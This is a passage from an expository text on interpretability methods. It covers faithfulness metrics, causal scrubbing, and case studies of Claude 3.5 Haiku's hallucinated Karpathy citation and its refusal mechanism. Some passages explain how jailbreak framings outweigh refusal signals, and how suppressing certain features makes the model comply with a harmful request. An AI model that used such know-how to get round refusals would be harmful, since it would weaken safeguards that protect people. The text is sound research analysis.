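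In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured the same circuit again with small changes to the ablation. The score fell when they replaced activations outside the circuit with those from one other prompt instead of an average over many. It also fell when they ablated every position in the text instead of selected ones. It rose when they ablated connections instead of whole components, and one such test gave a median well above 100%. Some settings gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name.

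These differences arise partly because each type of ablation deletes different information. All the prompts in this test call for a name, so replacing activations with their average over the prompts keeps the information that a name comes next and deletes only which name it is. Replacing them with zeros deletes both, so a circuit tested this way must also include the components that cause the model to output a name. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers must specify both the prompts and the ablation to define a task.

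The same choice would affect an explanation of a refusal. If researchers average over only harmful requests, the ablated model still has the information that the request is harmful, so a circuit that detects harm will seem to contribute little. If they average over both harmful and harmless requests, the same circuit may seem to explain nearly everything.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. If we average first, the circuit recovers about 98% of the full model's logit difference. If we divide first, it recovers 75% on one prompt and 1,000% on the other, for an average of about 538%. Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. By their measurements,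 the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

Later studies found the same sensitivity. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), researchers found circuits by replacing activations outside the circuit with ones from a contrasting prompt. When they used averages instead, a circuit for a Python documentation task in Gemma-3-1B scored 0.00, while one for the same task in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the connections in the circuit, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. However, Li and Subramani's conclusions held when they repeated their experiments with averages in place of zeros.

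### A high share and a wrong prediction

Opposing influences can make a high share misleading even when researchers have measured everything correctly. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score is above 0, and a prompt wraps a harmful topic in a harmless framing. The numbers are invented:

| Influence on the refusal score | Amount |
|---|---|
| Harmful topic | +4.0 |
| Harmless framing | −3.6 |
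| Unexplained part | −0.6 |
| Total | −0.2 |

The explanation names the topic and the framing. The absolute values of all the influences add up to 8.2, and these two account for 7.6 of that, or 93%. But with their signs included, the two add up to +0.4, which predicts a refusal, while the model's actual score is −0.2 and it complies.

The named influences are large but nearly cancel, so the unexplained part determines the outcome. Comparing the unexplained part with the explained total is therefore more informative. Here the unexplained part is 0.6 and the explained total is only 0.4, so the unexplained part is large enough to reverse the prediction. An explanation that covers a much lower share can be safer to predict from. If a harmful topic adds 4.0 and the unexplained part subtracts 2.7, the explanation covers only 60% of the influence but correctly predicts a refusal.

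Jailbreaks may often produce the more troublesome pattern. The harmful topic is still in the prompt and may still push towards a refusal, and the rewording only has to outweigh that push slightly. The recovered fraction would show the error in the table if researchers computed it for this prompt alone. If the fully ablated model scores 0, the fraction is 0.4 divided by −0.2, or −200%.

### An average that hides two errors

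Averaging over prompts can hide such errors completely. Suppose the components in an explanation add 3 to the refusal score on one prompt and 1 on another, but according to the explanation they add 1 and 3. Suppose also that nothing else affects the score and the fully ablated model scores 0. The true and explained averages are both 2, so the recovered fraction is 100%.

If the model refuses when the score is above 2, it refuses the first prompt and answers the second, but the explanation predicts the opposite each time. Measuring the gap on each prompt before averaging reveals the problem, because the gap is 2 both times, as large as the average effect the explanation is supposed to account for.

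### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than mean ablation, the replacement of activations with averages. Mean ablation tests whether a model can do without the parts that an explanation leaves out. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* also tests the claims about the parts that an explanation includes, by having researchers make the swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. (Redwood is an AI safety research organisation.)

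Take the explanation that a model turns the city into a state and then the state into a capital. Researchers could scrub it as follows:

1. They collect prompts about many cities and start with the Dallas prompt.
2. According to the explanation, only the state matters after the middle step. They therefore replace the activation that is supposed to represent the state with one from a prompt about another Texan city, such as Houston.
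3. According to the explanation, activations outside this route don't matter. They replace these with activations from randomly chosen prompts, including ones about other states.
4. They run the model with all the swaps in place and check whether it still answers "Austin". They repeat this for many prompts and compare the average loss with the normal one.

If the model also uses a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, the random swaps will scramble it and the loss will rise, showing that the explanation is incomplete.

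The full test is often impractical because, as Miller and colleagues note, the number of paths through a model grows exponentially with the number of layers. It is also hard to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits from models trained to have few connections. Under mean ablation, these circuits were a substantial advance in faithfulness for such small components. They were not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and in early results, even one condition of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

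An explanation can pass causal scrubbing and still be false. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on artificial networks whose true workings were known. The method identified the true explanations but failed to reject some false ones, mainly because the swaps made the network better on some inputs and worse on others. These effects cancelled out, so the average loss recovered completely. One remedy is to compare outputs prompt by prompt. Another is to have a critic choose, from the swaps the explanation allows, those that lower its score the most.

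Causal scrubbing also can't show whether an explanation is specific enough. If one explanation describes a single step and another describes three, but both assign the same output to every input, the test can't distinguish them. An explanation in which every detail of the model matters passes automatically, because it allows no swaps.

### Counterfactual prediction

A causal-scrubbing test checks predictions that certain changes will make no difference. A useful explanation should also support predictions that something will change. A counterfactual prediction is about what the model will do when researchers change the prompt or the model's internals in a stated way. For example, researchers might predict that the model will answer Sacramento if they replace Dallas with Oakland in the prompt, or that it will name another state's capital if they subtract the Texas features from its internals.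 Sharkey and colleagues treat good predictions as the basic check on any hypothesis about a network, including predictions of how ablating one component will affect others.

The simplest score is accuracy, the fraction of forecasts that come true. It means little without a baseline. If 80% of edits leave the model's reply unchanged, someone who always answers "no change" scores 80% without knowing anything about the model. One way to correct for this is to measure how much of the remaining room for improvement an explanation fills:

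$$\text{skill} = \frac{A_{\text{explanation}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}{1 - A_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here $A$ stands for accuracy. Suppose researchers make 100 edits and 20 of them change the reply. Using an explanation, they forecast 25 changes and are right about 15. They are also right about 70 of the 80 edits that change nothing, so their accuracy is 85%. Always forecasting "no change" would be 80% accurate, so their skill is (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 0.25. It also helps to report accuracy separately for edits that change the reply and edits that don't. With the explanation, the researchers correctly forecast 75% of the changes, while always forecasting "no change" would miss them all.

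"No change" is a weak baseline, so researchers should also calculate the skill against guesses made without internals.

Researchers get more information from forecasts of probabilities than from forecasts of single answers. If a model says "yes" with probability $y$ and the forecast was $\hat{y}$, they can score the forecast with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$y \log \frac{y}{\hat{y}} + (1-y) \log \frac{1-y}{1-\hat{y}}$$

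A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts score higher. If the true probability is 0.9, a forecast of 0.8 scores about 0.04 and a forecast of 0.5 scores about 0.37. Under plain accuracy, forecasts of 0.8 and 0.99 would be equally good, because both favour "yes".

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used this score to benchmark explanations. GPT-4 predicted how smaller models would answer yes-or-no questions on topics such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. For each new question, it saw ten similar ones with the smaller model's answers. It also saw explanations of those answers in one condition but not in the control, so the difference between the two measured what the explanations added. On average they added nothing, although none of the methods tested produced circuits. The paper also compared GPT-4's predictions with simple rules, such as copying the answer to the most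 similar known question.

Two features of their design would suit any test of this kind. The new questions included phrases absent from the examples, so GPT-4 could not succeed just by interpolating between familiar cases. GPT-4 also received no explanation of the answer it had to predict, because that could give the answer away.

### Why prediction is not enough

Mills and colleagues point out that a copy of the model's weights, offered as an "explanation", would allow perfect forecasts. But people would understand no more than before, as with a derivation from the network's arithmetic, so the forecasts have to come from what a person has understood.

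A short rule can also predict behaviour well without identifying its cause. Suppose the quiz app's model refuses most prompts that contain the word "answer", because most players who want the solution use that word. A rule based on the word will predict many refusals correctly, even if the model is responding to the player's purpose and not to the word. In that case, the rule will fail when a player uses "answer" in a harmless question, but a test with few such prompts won't reveal this.

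Testing an explanation on more edited prompts doesn't always show whether it is right. Schoolbook addition and the parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses give the same sum wherever both work correctly, so predicting the model's sums can't show which method it used. Researchers have to predict what happens when they change the model's internals. If the model has a separate path for the last digit, disabling that path should make the last digit wrong but leave the sum roughly the right size, a pattern that schoolbook addition doesn't imply.

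### Rare outputs

If a model answers only one harmful request in every 1,000, an explanation that implies the model always refuses is right 99.9% of the time but misses the one case we want to explain. The recovered fraction doesn't reflect this failure either. If a refusal counts as 1, an answer counts as 0 and the fully ablated model never refuses, the full model averages 0.999 and the explanation gives 1, so the share explained is 100.1%.

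Researchers can deal with this by testing prompts similar to the one that produced the rare output. For example, they can edit a jailbreak prompt until about half of the versions work, so that always guessing the same outcome scores only about 50%. The result then depends heavily on which edits they choose. It also applies only to variants of that prompt, and an explanation that predicts every variant may fail on a jailbreak that works differently. Finding other examples by chance is slow, since at a rate of one in 1,000 it takes about 10,000 requests to collect ten.

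Some hallucinations are also hard to predict because the sampling step picked an improbable output. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 gave "15 June" a probability of 1%, counting all the tokens in the date. Even a perfect explanation could forecast only a 1% chance of that reply, and it might give another date a higher probability. Researchers should compare the forecast with the model's own probability, which they can compute, rather than with the single date the model produced. Someone who knew nothing about the model might give every day of the year about 0.3%. The explanation's 1% is a better forecast, but a test that counts only correct dates would score both as wrong.

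## A hallucination: the paper Andrej Karpathy did not write

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent deep learning researcher. The model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by three other people. When the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors and less famous than Karpathy, the model apologised and replied that it could not confidently name one.

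False citations are a common kind of hallucination. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) cites a count across 42 topics in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. The Karpathy reply is unusual because researchers examined the model's internals to find out why it occurred, and had a natural comparison in the Batson reply.

### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues worked out the mechanism using simpler questions about sport. Without chat formatting, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It has no information about Batkin, but such text usually continues with a sport, so it guesses one. In a chat, the same model declines to answer, seemingly because training it to act as an assistant added something that suppresses the guess.

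The attribution graph for the first token of the apology suggests what that is:

1. Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features. The researchers chose this label because the features tend to be active when an assistant questions a premise or says that it lacks information. Every chat has the format, so these features are active by default.
2. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. A general feature for first names also feeds them, so the model seems to treat names as unfamiliar by default too.
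3. Features related to sport push the model to name a sport, but the push towards an apology is stronger.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features that are active by default. Two routes then lead to the answer. One depends on Jordan, and the other promotes naming a sport in general.

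The Batson prompt works like the Batkin prompt. The "can't answer" features are active, two features that seem to represent unknown names support them, and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt is active. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" features are active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppress the "can't answer" group. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model recognised Karpathy's name without knowing his papers, where "recognised" means only that these features respond to the name. The circuit that determines whether the model answers may be separate from the one that finds the answer, so the first can permit an answer when the second has not found one.

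### What the interventions changed

The researchers tested this account by raising and lowering the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself:

| Prompt | Normal reply | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Raise "known answer" and "known entity" features | Names a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Lower "known answer" features | Sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
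| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Raise "unknown name" features | Does not decline |
| Batson's paper | Declines | Raise "known answer" features | Hallucinates, and more strongly as the features rise |
| Karpathy's paper | Gives the false title | Lower "known answer" and "known entity" features substantially | Eventually declines |

Most of these results fit the account, and the last one bears directly on the hallucination. The failed attempt to make the model decline the Jordan question fits less well. If the "unknown name" features helped cause the apology about Batkin, raising them for Jordan should at least have pushed the model towards an apology. Perhaps the Jordan features suppressed the "can't answer" group too strongly, or the "unknown name" features may matter less than the graph implies.

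Lindsey and colleagues had to use interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity to get interesting effects. They take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. This also makes it unclear how much the recognised name contributed to the original answer to the Karpathy prompt.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the model declines whenever the total input to its "can't answer" features is above 5. On the Karpathy prompt, the chat format adds 6, the weakly active "known entity" features subtract 0.5, and an unidentified influence subtracts 2. The total is 3.5, so the model answers. Switching the "known entity" features off raises the total only to 4, and the model still answers. Driving them to minus three times their normal strength turns their −0.5 into +1.5. This raises the total to 5.5, so the model declines, as the account predicts, even though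 the unidentified influence had lowered the original total four times as much as the "known entity" features had.

The experiment does show that these features can control whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers. To show that their normal activity was decisive, researchers would have to get a refusal by setting them to zero, or to the level they have on the Batson prompt.

The changes in the reply are also better evidence than the changes in other features. In these experiments, the researchers hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer. Before that layer, the direct effect of one feature on another automatically matches the graph. The method doesn't guarantee that the model will decline to answer, so its declining supports the explanation.

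### Why this title?

The account addresses why the model answered instead of declining. That choice appears at the start of the reply, where the model wrote "One notable paper" instead of "I apologize". *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) studies the same kind of choice and distinguishes it from refusing harmful requests, because the issue is whether the model knows enough to answer.

The account explains little about why the model named this paper and not another. Lindsey and colleagues regard the title as a reasonable guess, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is one of the best known in the field. But many other famous deep learning papers would have been equally reasonable guesses.

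*Popular but Wrong* (2025), which compared many wrong answers from language models with the right ones, suggests two more specific possibilities. Sometimes the model chose something more popular, such as a better-known director than the one who made the film. Sometimes it chose something that often appears alongside the subject of the question, such as the film's producer. Either could have happened here, because the paper attributed to Karpathy is famous and texts about him often mention ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

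Fame alone seems unlikely to be the general explanation. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models had to choose between two scientists. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of all questions, but in only 45% to 57% of the questions the models hallucinated on. So the models were less likely to err when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

Another possibility is that the model half-remembered a real paper. Karpathy is a co-author of "ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge", which begins with the same word as the title the model gave. If the model was heading for that paper, it went wrong at the second word, when it wrote "Classification" instead of "Large". An audit of invented references, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), found that this kind of near miss is common. It classed 31% of the references it couldn't verify as corrupted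 versions of real titles, and only 6% as having no detectable resemblance to any indexed work. (Another 58% were probably real papers that narrowly missed its threshold for a match.)

This possibility also affects the main account. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had some memory of Karpathy's real paper, the activation of the "known answer" features was not simply a mistake, and the model failed partly in recall. One false title doesn't show that the model knew none of his papers. Researchers could ask it for several of them, or ask whether Karpathy wrote the ImageNet challenge paper. They could also draw an attribution graph for the second word of the title, where the two papers' titles first differ.

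### Known and unknown names in other models

Four prompts to one model can't show how general the mechanism is. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Do I Know This Entity?*, which covers two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model and repeats the main analysis on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

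They then used sparse autoencoders to look at the activations on the last token of each name. For every feature, they computed a separation score:

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f_{\text{known}}$ is the fraction of known names on which the feature is active, and $f_{\text{unknown}}$ is the same fraction for unknown names. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find unknown-name features, they reversed the subtraction. They chose the features with the highest minimum score across the four categories, so a feature that worked only for films would rank below one that worked reasonably well for all four.

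The best features worked across all four categories. The unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men", while the known-name feature responded to the correct versions. The researchers also tried 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. As expected, the unknown-name features were active more often on these, and the known-name features less often.

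In the steering experiments that Google DeepMind cites, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they added the unknown-name direction, the model declined almost every time. When they altered its weights so that no component could write in that direction, it declined much less often than usual. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

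These results support the idea that recognising a name affects whether a model answers. They give less support to the step the Karpathy account needs, in which known-name features switch off a refusal, because that intervention had a small effect. The two findings could still be consistent if known-name features work by suppressing unknown-name features, since removing the unknown-name direction altogether would then have the same effect more fully.

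Strong interventions are an issue here too. Ferrando and colleagues added directions about twice as long as the activation vectors. If a direction is roughly perpendicular to the original activation, it then makes up about 80% of the new vector's squared length, so the model's internal state is very different from normal. They compared the results with those for ten random features added at the same strength, which guards against crediting one direction with an effect that any equally large addition would have.

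They also found that certain attention heads in Gemma, which move facts about a name to the position where the answer begins, attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even when the name was famous, and adding the known-name direction increased it. So in Gemma, recognition affects the recall of facts as well as the decision to answer. If Claude 3.5 Haiku works in the same way, recognising Karpathy's name would have held back the apology and also strengthened the attempt to retrieve facts about him.

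However, the 100 questions resemble the Batkin prompt more than the Karpathy prompt, because they concern names about which the model got everything wrong. The model recognised Karpathy's name and probably knew some facts about him, but got this one wrong. Ferrando and colleagues would have classed such a name as known or discarded it, so their steering tests on unknown names don't cover this case.

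Two later studies of Polish language models come closer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examined the Bielik family. Even in a version with 1.5 billion parameters, a linear probe separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but models of all sizes rarely declined to answer. The models therefore had a signal that a name was unfamiliar, but it had little effect on their replies. The signal was also a poor guide to whether their statements about familiar names were true, and the paper warns against using it to detect errors of that kind, which include the Karpathy reply.

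The signal was only moderately good at distinguishing real but obscure names from invented ones. This fits the Batson reply, in which the model declined to name a paper by someone who has written several. The other study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), found that steering could suppress refusals as easily as cause them.

### Signals that predict a false answer

Researchers can also look for signs of a hallucination without working out how the model produced it. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six open models for neurons that are more active during false answers. They asked each model every trivia question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. GPT-4o marked the words that contained the answer. The researchers then measured the size of each neuron's contribution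 relative to its layer's total output while the model wrote those words.

They then trained a simple classifier to tell false answers from true ones, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. Fewer than one neuron in 1,000 kept a positive weight, and they called these H-Neurons. The table compares the classifier's accuracy, averaged over the six models, with that of classifiers trained on the same number of random neurons.

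| Test questions | H-Neurons, average | Random neurons, average | H-Neurons, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 78.8% | 62.4% | 70.1% |
| Web search questions (NQ-Open) | 68.8% | 57.2% | 63.3% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 71.4% | 58.3% | 66.0% |
| Questions about invented things | 80.9% | 62.3% | 43.1% |

The H-Neurons do contain useful information, some of which transfers from trivia to medicine. For invented things, the classifier's accuracy varied widely around the average. It was right 96.7% of the time for Llama-3.3-70B but only 43.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, where random neurons did better. In Mistral-7B, random neurons reached 80.9%, so the H-Neurons added only about 10 points.

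An accuracy of 80% is also less useful for judging a single reply than it sounds. The classifier's question-answering tests had equal numbers of true and false answers. Suppose instead that only 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are false, and that a detector correctly classifies 80% of the false answers and 80% of the true ones. It will flag 80 false answers and 180 true ones, so a flagged answer has about a 31% chance of being false.

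Later tests give different results on how well the signal transfers. They use AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested five models on six subjects, including law, finance and faults in computer code. Classifiers averaged 0.783 on the subject they were trained on, but 0.563 on a different one.

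*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) reports better transfer between three sets of factual questions in Gemma 3 4B. A classifier trained on trivia scored 0.868 on biomedical questions, higher than it did on trivia. A classifier trained on biomedical questions scored 0.969 on those questions but only 0.626 on trivia. These subjects are more alike than law and computer code, which may explain part of the disagreement with Vaddi and Vaddi. Researchers would still need to test a detector trained on trivia on citations before relying on it to check one.

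Cavus and colleagues also found that 19 of 22 H-Neurons had activity that closely tracked that of neurons the classifier hadn't chosen. When they resampled the training data, the classifier picked a partly different set, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question. The method seems to pick a few representatives from a larger group that carries the same information. So it would be misleading to say that these particular neurons caused a false answer, even if their activity predicted it.

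Gao and colleagues did try to establish a cause by multiplying the activity of the H-Neurons by factors between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made the models more compliant. For example, the models became more likely to answer questions with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers, and to give up a correct answer when a user objected. The effect was uneven, and in some models compliance fell again at intermediate or high factors. Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons produce a general tendency to comply, and that guessing an answer is one form of it.

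In a smaller experiment by Cavus and colleagues, silencing the H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. This is surprising, because silencing neurons that cause false answers should leave accuracy the same or improve it. Cavus and colleagues count the drop as support for a causal role, but it has at least two possible explanations. Their scoring treated refusals as wrong, so the model may have been declining questions it would otherwise have got right, as Gao and colleagues' theory predicts. Or silencing the neurons may have slightly damaged the model's general abilities, which Cavus and colleagues say they didn't test.

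H-Neurons also don't explain why the model answered in the Karpathy case instead of refusing. Gao and colleagues compared true answers with false ones and left out replies such as "I don't know", so their classifier was not trained to distinguish answers from refusals. Its input is neuron activity measured while the model is writing the answer, which is too late to explain why the model started to answer.

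Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that partly predicts, before the model answers, whether it will be right. They compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, leaving out those it declined, and the best feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.732. It was also active on ordinary text about things nobody knew or had disclosed, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The feature might therefore represent uncertainty, although it would miss many errors.

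Probes can also check names and other specific items inside long replies, where one sentence may be true and the next invented. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained such probes on about 25,000 samples, a mix of long replies and short trivia answers. It tested them on 2,000 long-form prompts similar to the training data, on medical questions, and on mathematics problems, which contain no names to check. The medical and mathematics sets are hard tests of whether the probes work on new kinds of material, because the training data included nothing like them.

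Each probe was trained on one model's activations, but the training texts came from several models. Some of those activations therefore arose while the model processed false claims written by another model. A signal that appears in those conditions can't reflect only the process that leads the model to make something up. It may represent how well a claim fits what the model has learned, which would make it useful for detecting false claims but wouldn't explain why the model produced them.

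### What training incentives can explain

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucinations without referring to features or neurons. They argue that models guess because training and testing reward guessing. This broadly fits the history of the Karpathy case. Without the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed Batkin's sport, and later training taught it to decline such questions in a chat.

The theory predicts errors on the titles of papers, as it does on birthdays. An earlier theoretical paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), gives references as an example of facts that a model cannot work out from a rule.

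But the same model, with the same training history, answered both prompts, so the incentives alone can't explain why it guessed when asked about Karpathy and declined when asked about Batson. A full explanation has to include something that differed between the prompts, and the "known answer" features are a candidate.

The two accounts can be combined. Suppose a model can correctly name one of a researcher's papers 70% of the time when it recognises the researcher's name, and 2% of the time when it doesn't. Under the usual scoring, guessing scores better on average than saying "I don't know" in both cases. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points for a familiar name and 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 for an unfamiliar one. Training with such a penalty would favour a circuit much like the one Lindsey and colleagues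 describe, in which the model declines unless it recognises the name.

Such a model would still name a wrong paper for 30% of the researchers it recognised, and Karpathy could be one of them. A single hallucination is therefore not evidence that its developers rewarded it badly, because even a sensible rule produces some errors.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out another limit of the analysis by Kalai and colleagues. They name two contributors to hallucination, a model's inability to retrieve the fact and its incentive to answer anyway, but they don't separate the two empirically. They also don't change anything inside a trained model. Their analysis can't show whether the model that wrote the Karpathy reply had a faint memory of the right paper and lost it, or had no memory of it and guessed.

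But the theory has a practical use that the circuit lacks. Kalai and colleagues propose that developers change how existing tests score uncertain answers, which could reduce many kinds of hallucinations without anyone having to locate a feature first.

### The Karpathy case and the five tests

The explanation accounts for a clear contrast, in which the model named a paper for Karpathy but declined to name one for Batson. Interventions on the real model support it, although strong interventions are better evidence of what the features can do than of what they did in this case. On these two tests, it does better than most explanations of a hallucination, and certainly better than a detector that only flags an answer as probably false.

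Lindsey and colleagues don't state what fraction of the push towards answering in the Karpathy reply came from the "known entity" features, so it is hard to judge how much their explanation leaves out. The need for strong interventions suggests that the missing part is large. Attention is one likely place to look for it. In Gemma, recognizing a name partly works by changing how much the model attends to it, and attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. If Claude 3.5 Haiku does the same, its graph could not show that step.

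The account led to one successful prediction about the model's internals. Lindsey and colleagues first found the "known answer" features using a question about basketball. They then reasoned that the same features might be active for Karpathy in a question about research papers, and found that they were. This is much more convincing than if they had chosen the features afterward to fit the Karpathy reply.

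Predictions about new prompts would be a harder test. If the model answers because it recognizes the name, a slight misspelling of Karpathy's name might make it decline, just as "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature in Gemma. The strength of the "known entity" features should also predict whether the model answers when tested on a few hundred researchers, including those whose papers it doesn't know.

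Some evidence suggests that the simplest version of the account would fail such a test. *HalluLens* (2025) asked models about invented businesses and events in real places. The models declined less and hallucinated more about moderately common places than about the most familiar ones. If familiarity alone switched off refusals, they should have made up the most about the most familiar places. The paper suggests that models know enough about very familiar places to notice that something doesn't exist there. Recognition may therefore work together with a check on the particular fact. Karpathy may be familiar enough for the model to recognize his name, but not covered well enough in the training data for the check to catch the error.

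The account does worst when compared with a guess made without internals. Someone who has never seen an activation could use the rule that the model answers questions about famous people and declines the others. That rule is right for Jordan, Karpathy, Batkin and Batson, so on these four prompts the circuit doesn't help predict whether the model will answer. It does show where to intervene and explain why interventions there change the reply. To show that it also predicts better, researchers would need to test names for which the rule and the circuit give different predictions, such as a famous researcher whose name barely activates the "known entity" features. If the model apologised instead of naming a paper, the circuit's prediction would be right and the rule's wrong.

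## A refusal: the bleach and ammonia advertisement, and what refusals have in common

Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson because it lacked the answer, but it also declines requests that it could fulfil. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic chloramine gas when mixed. The model apologised and refused, although it will write an advertisement for either product alone.

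This comparison makes the case a good test, because checking for dangerous words one at a time would not distinguish the three advertisements. Both product names also appear in requests that the model accepts, so an explanation of the refusal has to show how the model combined the two names and how the combination led to an apology.

### From two cleaning products to an apology

Training taught Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin its refusals with "I apologize", so the researchers drew an attribution graph for the first token, "I". The graph suggests these steps:

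1. Features for the words "cleaning", "bleach" and "ammonia" activate features related to the dangers of mixing household cleaning products.
2. The danger features, together with features that respond to the chat format, activate a group of "harmful request" features.
3. These activate features related to an assistant refusing, which promote "I" as the first word of an apology. In practice, the boundaries between the groups in this chain are fuzzy.

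In the graph, the danger features also support a group of features associated with warning the user, but the features for the chat format and for refusal suppress that group. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that later training pushed the model so strongly towards its standard apology that it gives the apology instead of a warning, even where a warning would be appropriate.

However, the graph only partly explains the step that matters most for the contrast, in which attention brings information about both products to the same position. Features there can't respond to the combination until this happens. The graph can show both names feeding the danger features, but it takes attention patterns as given, so it can't show why attention brought the information together.

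### Suppressing each step

The researchers then suppressed three groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself and recorded its reply, taking the most likely token at each step.

| Suppressed features | Effect on other features | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing the products | The refusal and warning features weaken | Complies with the request, but adds a warning later |
| Harmful request | The refusal features weaken, but the danger features stay active | Something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement |
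| Chat format | The refusal features weaken and stop suppressing the warning features | Warns the user immediately |

In the first experiment, the model still gave a late warning because the researchers suppressed the danger features only while it processed the prompt. Once the model had written "bleach" and "ammonia" in its reply, those words could activate the features again.

The differences between the three replies are the best evidence for the explanation. The model wrote about the danger when the danger features were still active and complied when they were not. If the three groups only made refusals more likely in general, suppressing any of them should have produced an ordinary advertisement. The immediate warning is especially informative because someone who had read only the prompt and the apology would have little reason to expect it. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their feature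 groups and labels before measuring the effects, so they could not regroup the features to fit the results.

The experiments have the same weakness as those on the Karpathy reply, because the researchers pushed the features to minus two or three times their normal strength. Each result is also a single reply, so it doesn't show how often the model would respond that way if it sampled its tokens at random.

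New prompts could test the explanation without changing the model's internals. Some of the danger features also respond to related products such as vinegar, so the model should refuse to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and vinegar through the same mechanism. A request for a poster warning people never to mix bleach and ammonia should activate the danger features but not the harmful request features, and the model should write the poster. If the model refused, the explanation would need another step.

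### Two hundred other requests

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for the same steps in other refusals. Their cross-layer transcoder lets them estimate how strongly any two features are connected in general, not only on one prompt. They traced the inputs to a general "harmful request" feature, which included features for assassination, criminals and blackmail that are also active on ordinary text outside chats.

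They then drew attribution graphs for 200 varied prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests for testing refusals, and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and they were strongly connected to one another. Some represented particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer security. Others responded to many kinds of harmful request, mostly in chats, and received input from the features for particular dangers.

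The bleach refusal follows this pattern, because knowledge of a specific danger feeds a general response to harmful requests. The later steps are therefore common to many refusals, and the earlier steps distinguish this one. But the evidence for the general pattern is weaker than for the bleach case, because a high average influence across 200 graphs doesn't show that suppressing those features would reverse any particular refusal.

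Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this structure may have arisen because the model learned about many kinds of harm during its first stage of training, on ordinary text, and later training connected them to general features that trigger a refusal. They report as support that transcoders trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a transcoder learns features for whatever is common in its own training data. Assistants rarely refuse requests in ordinary text, so such a transcoder could miss refusal features regardless of when the model learned them.

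### One direction that controls refusals

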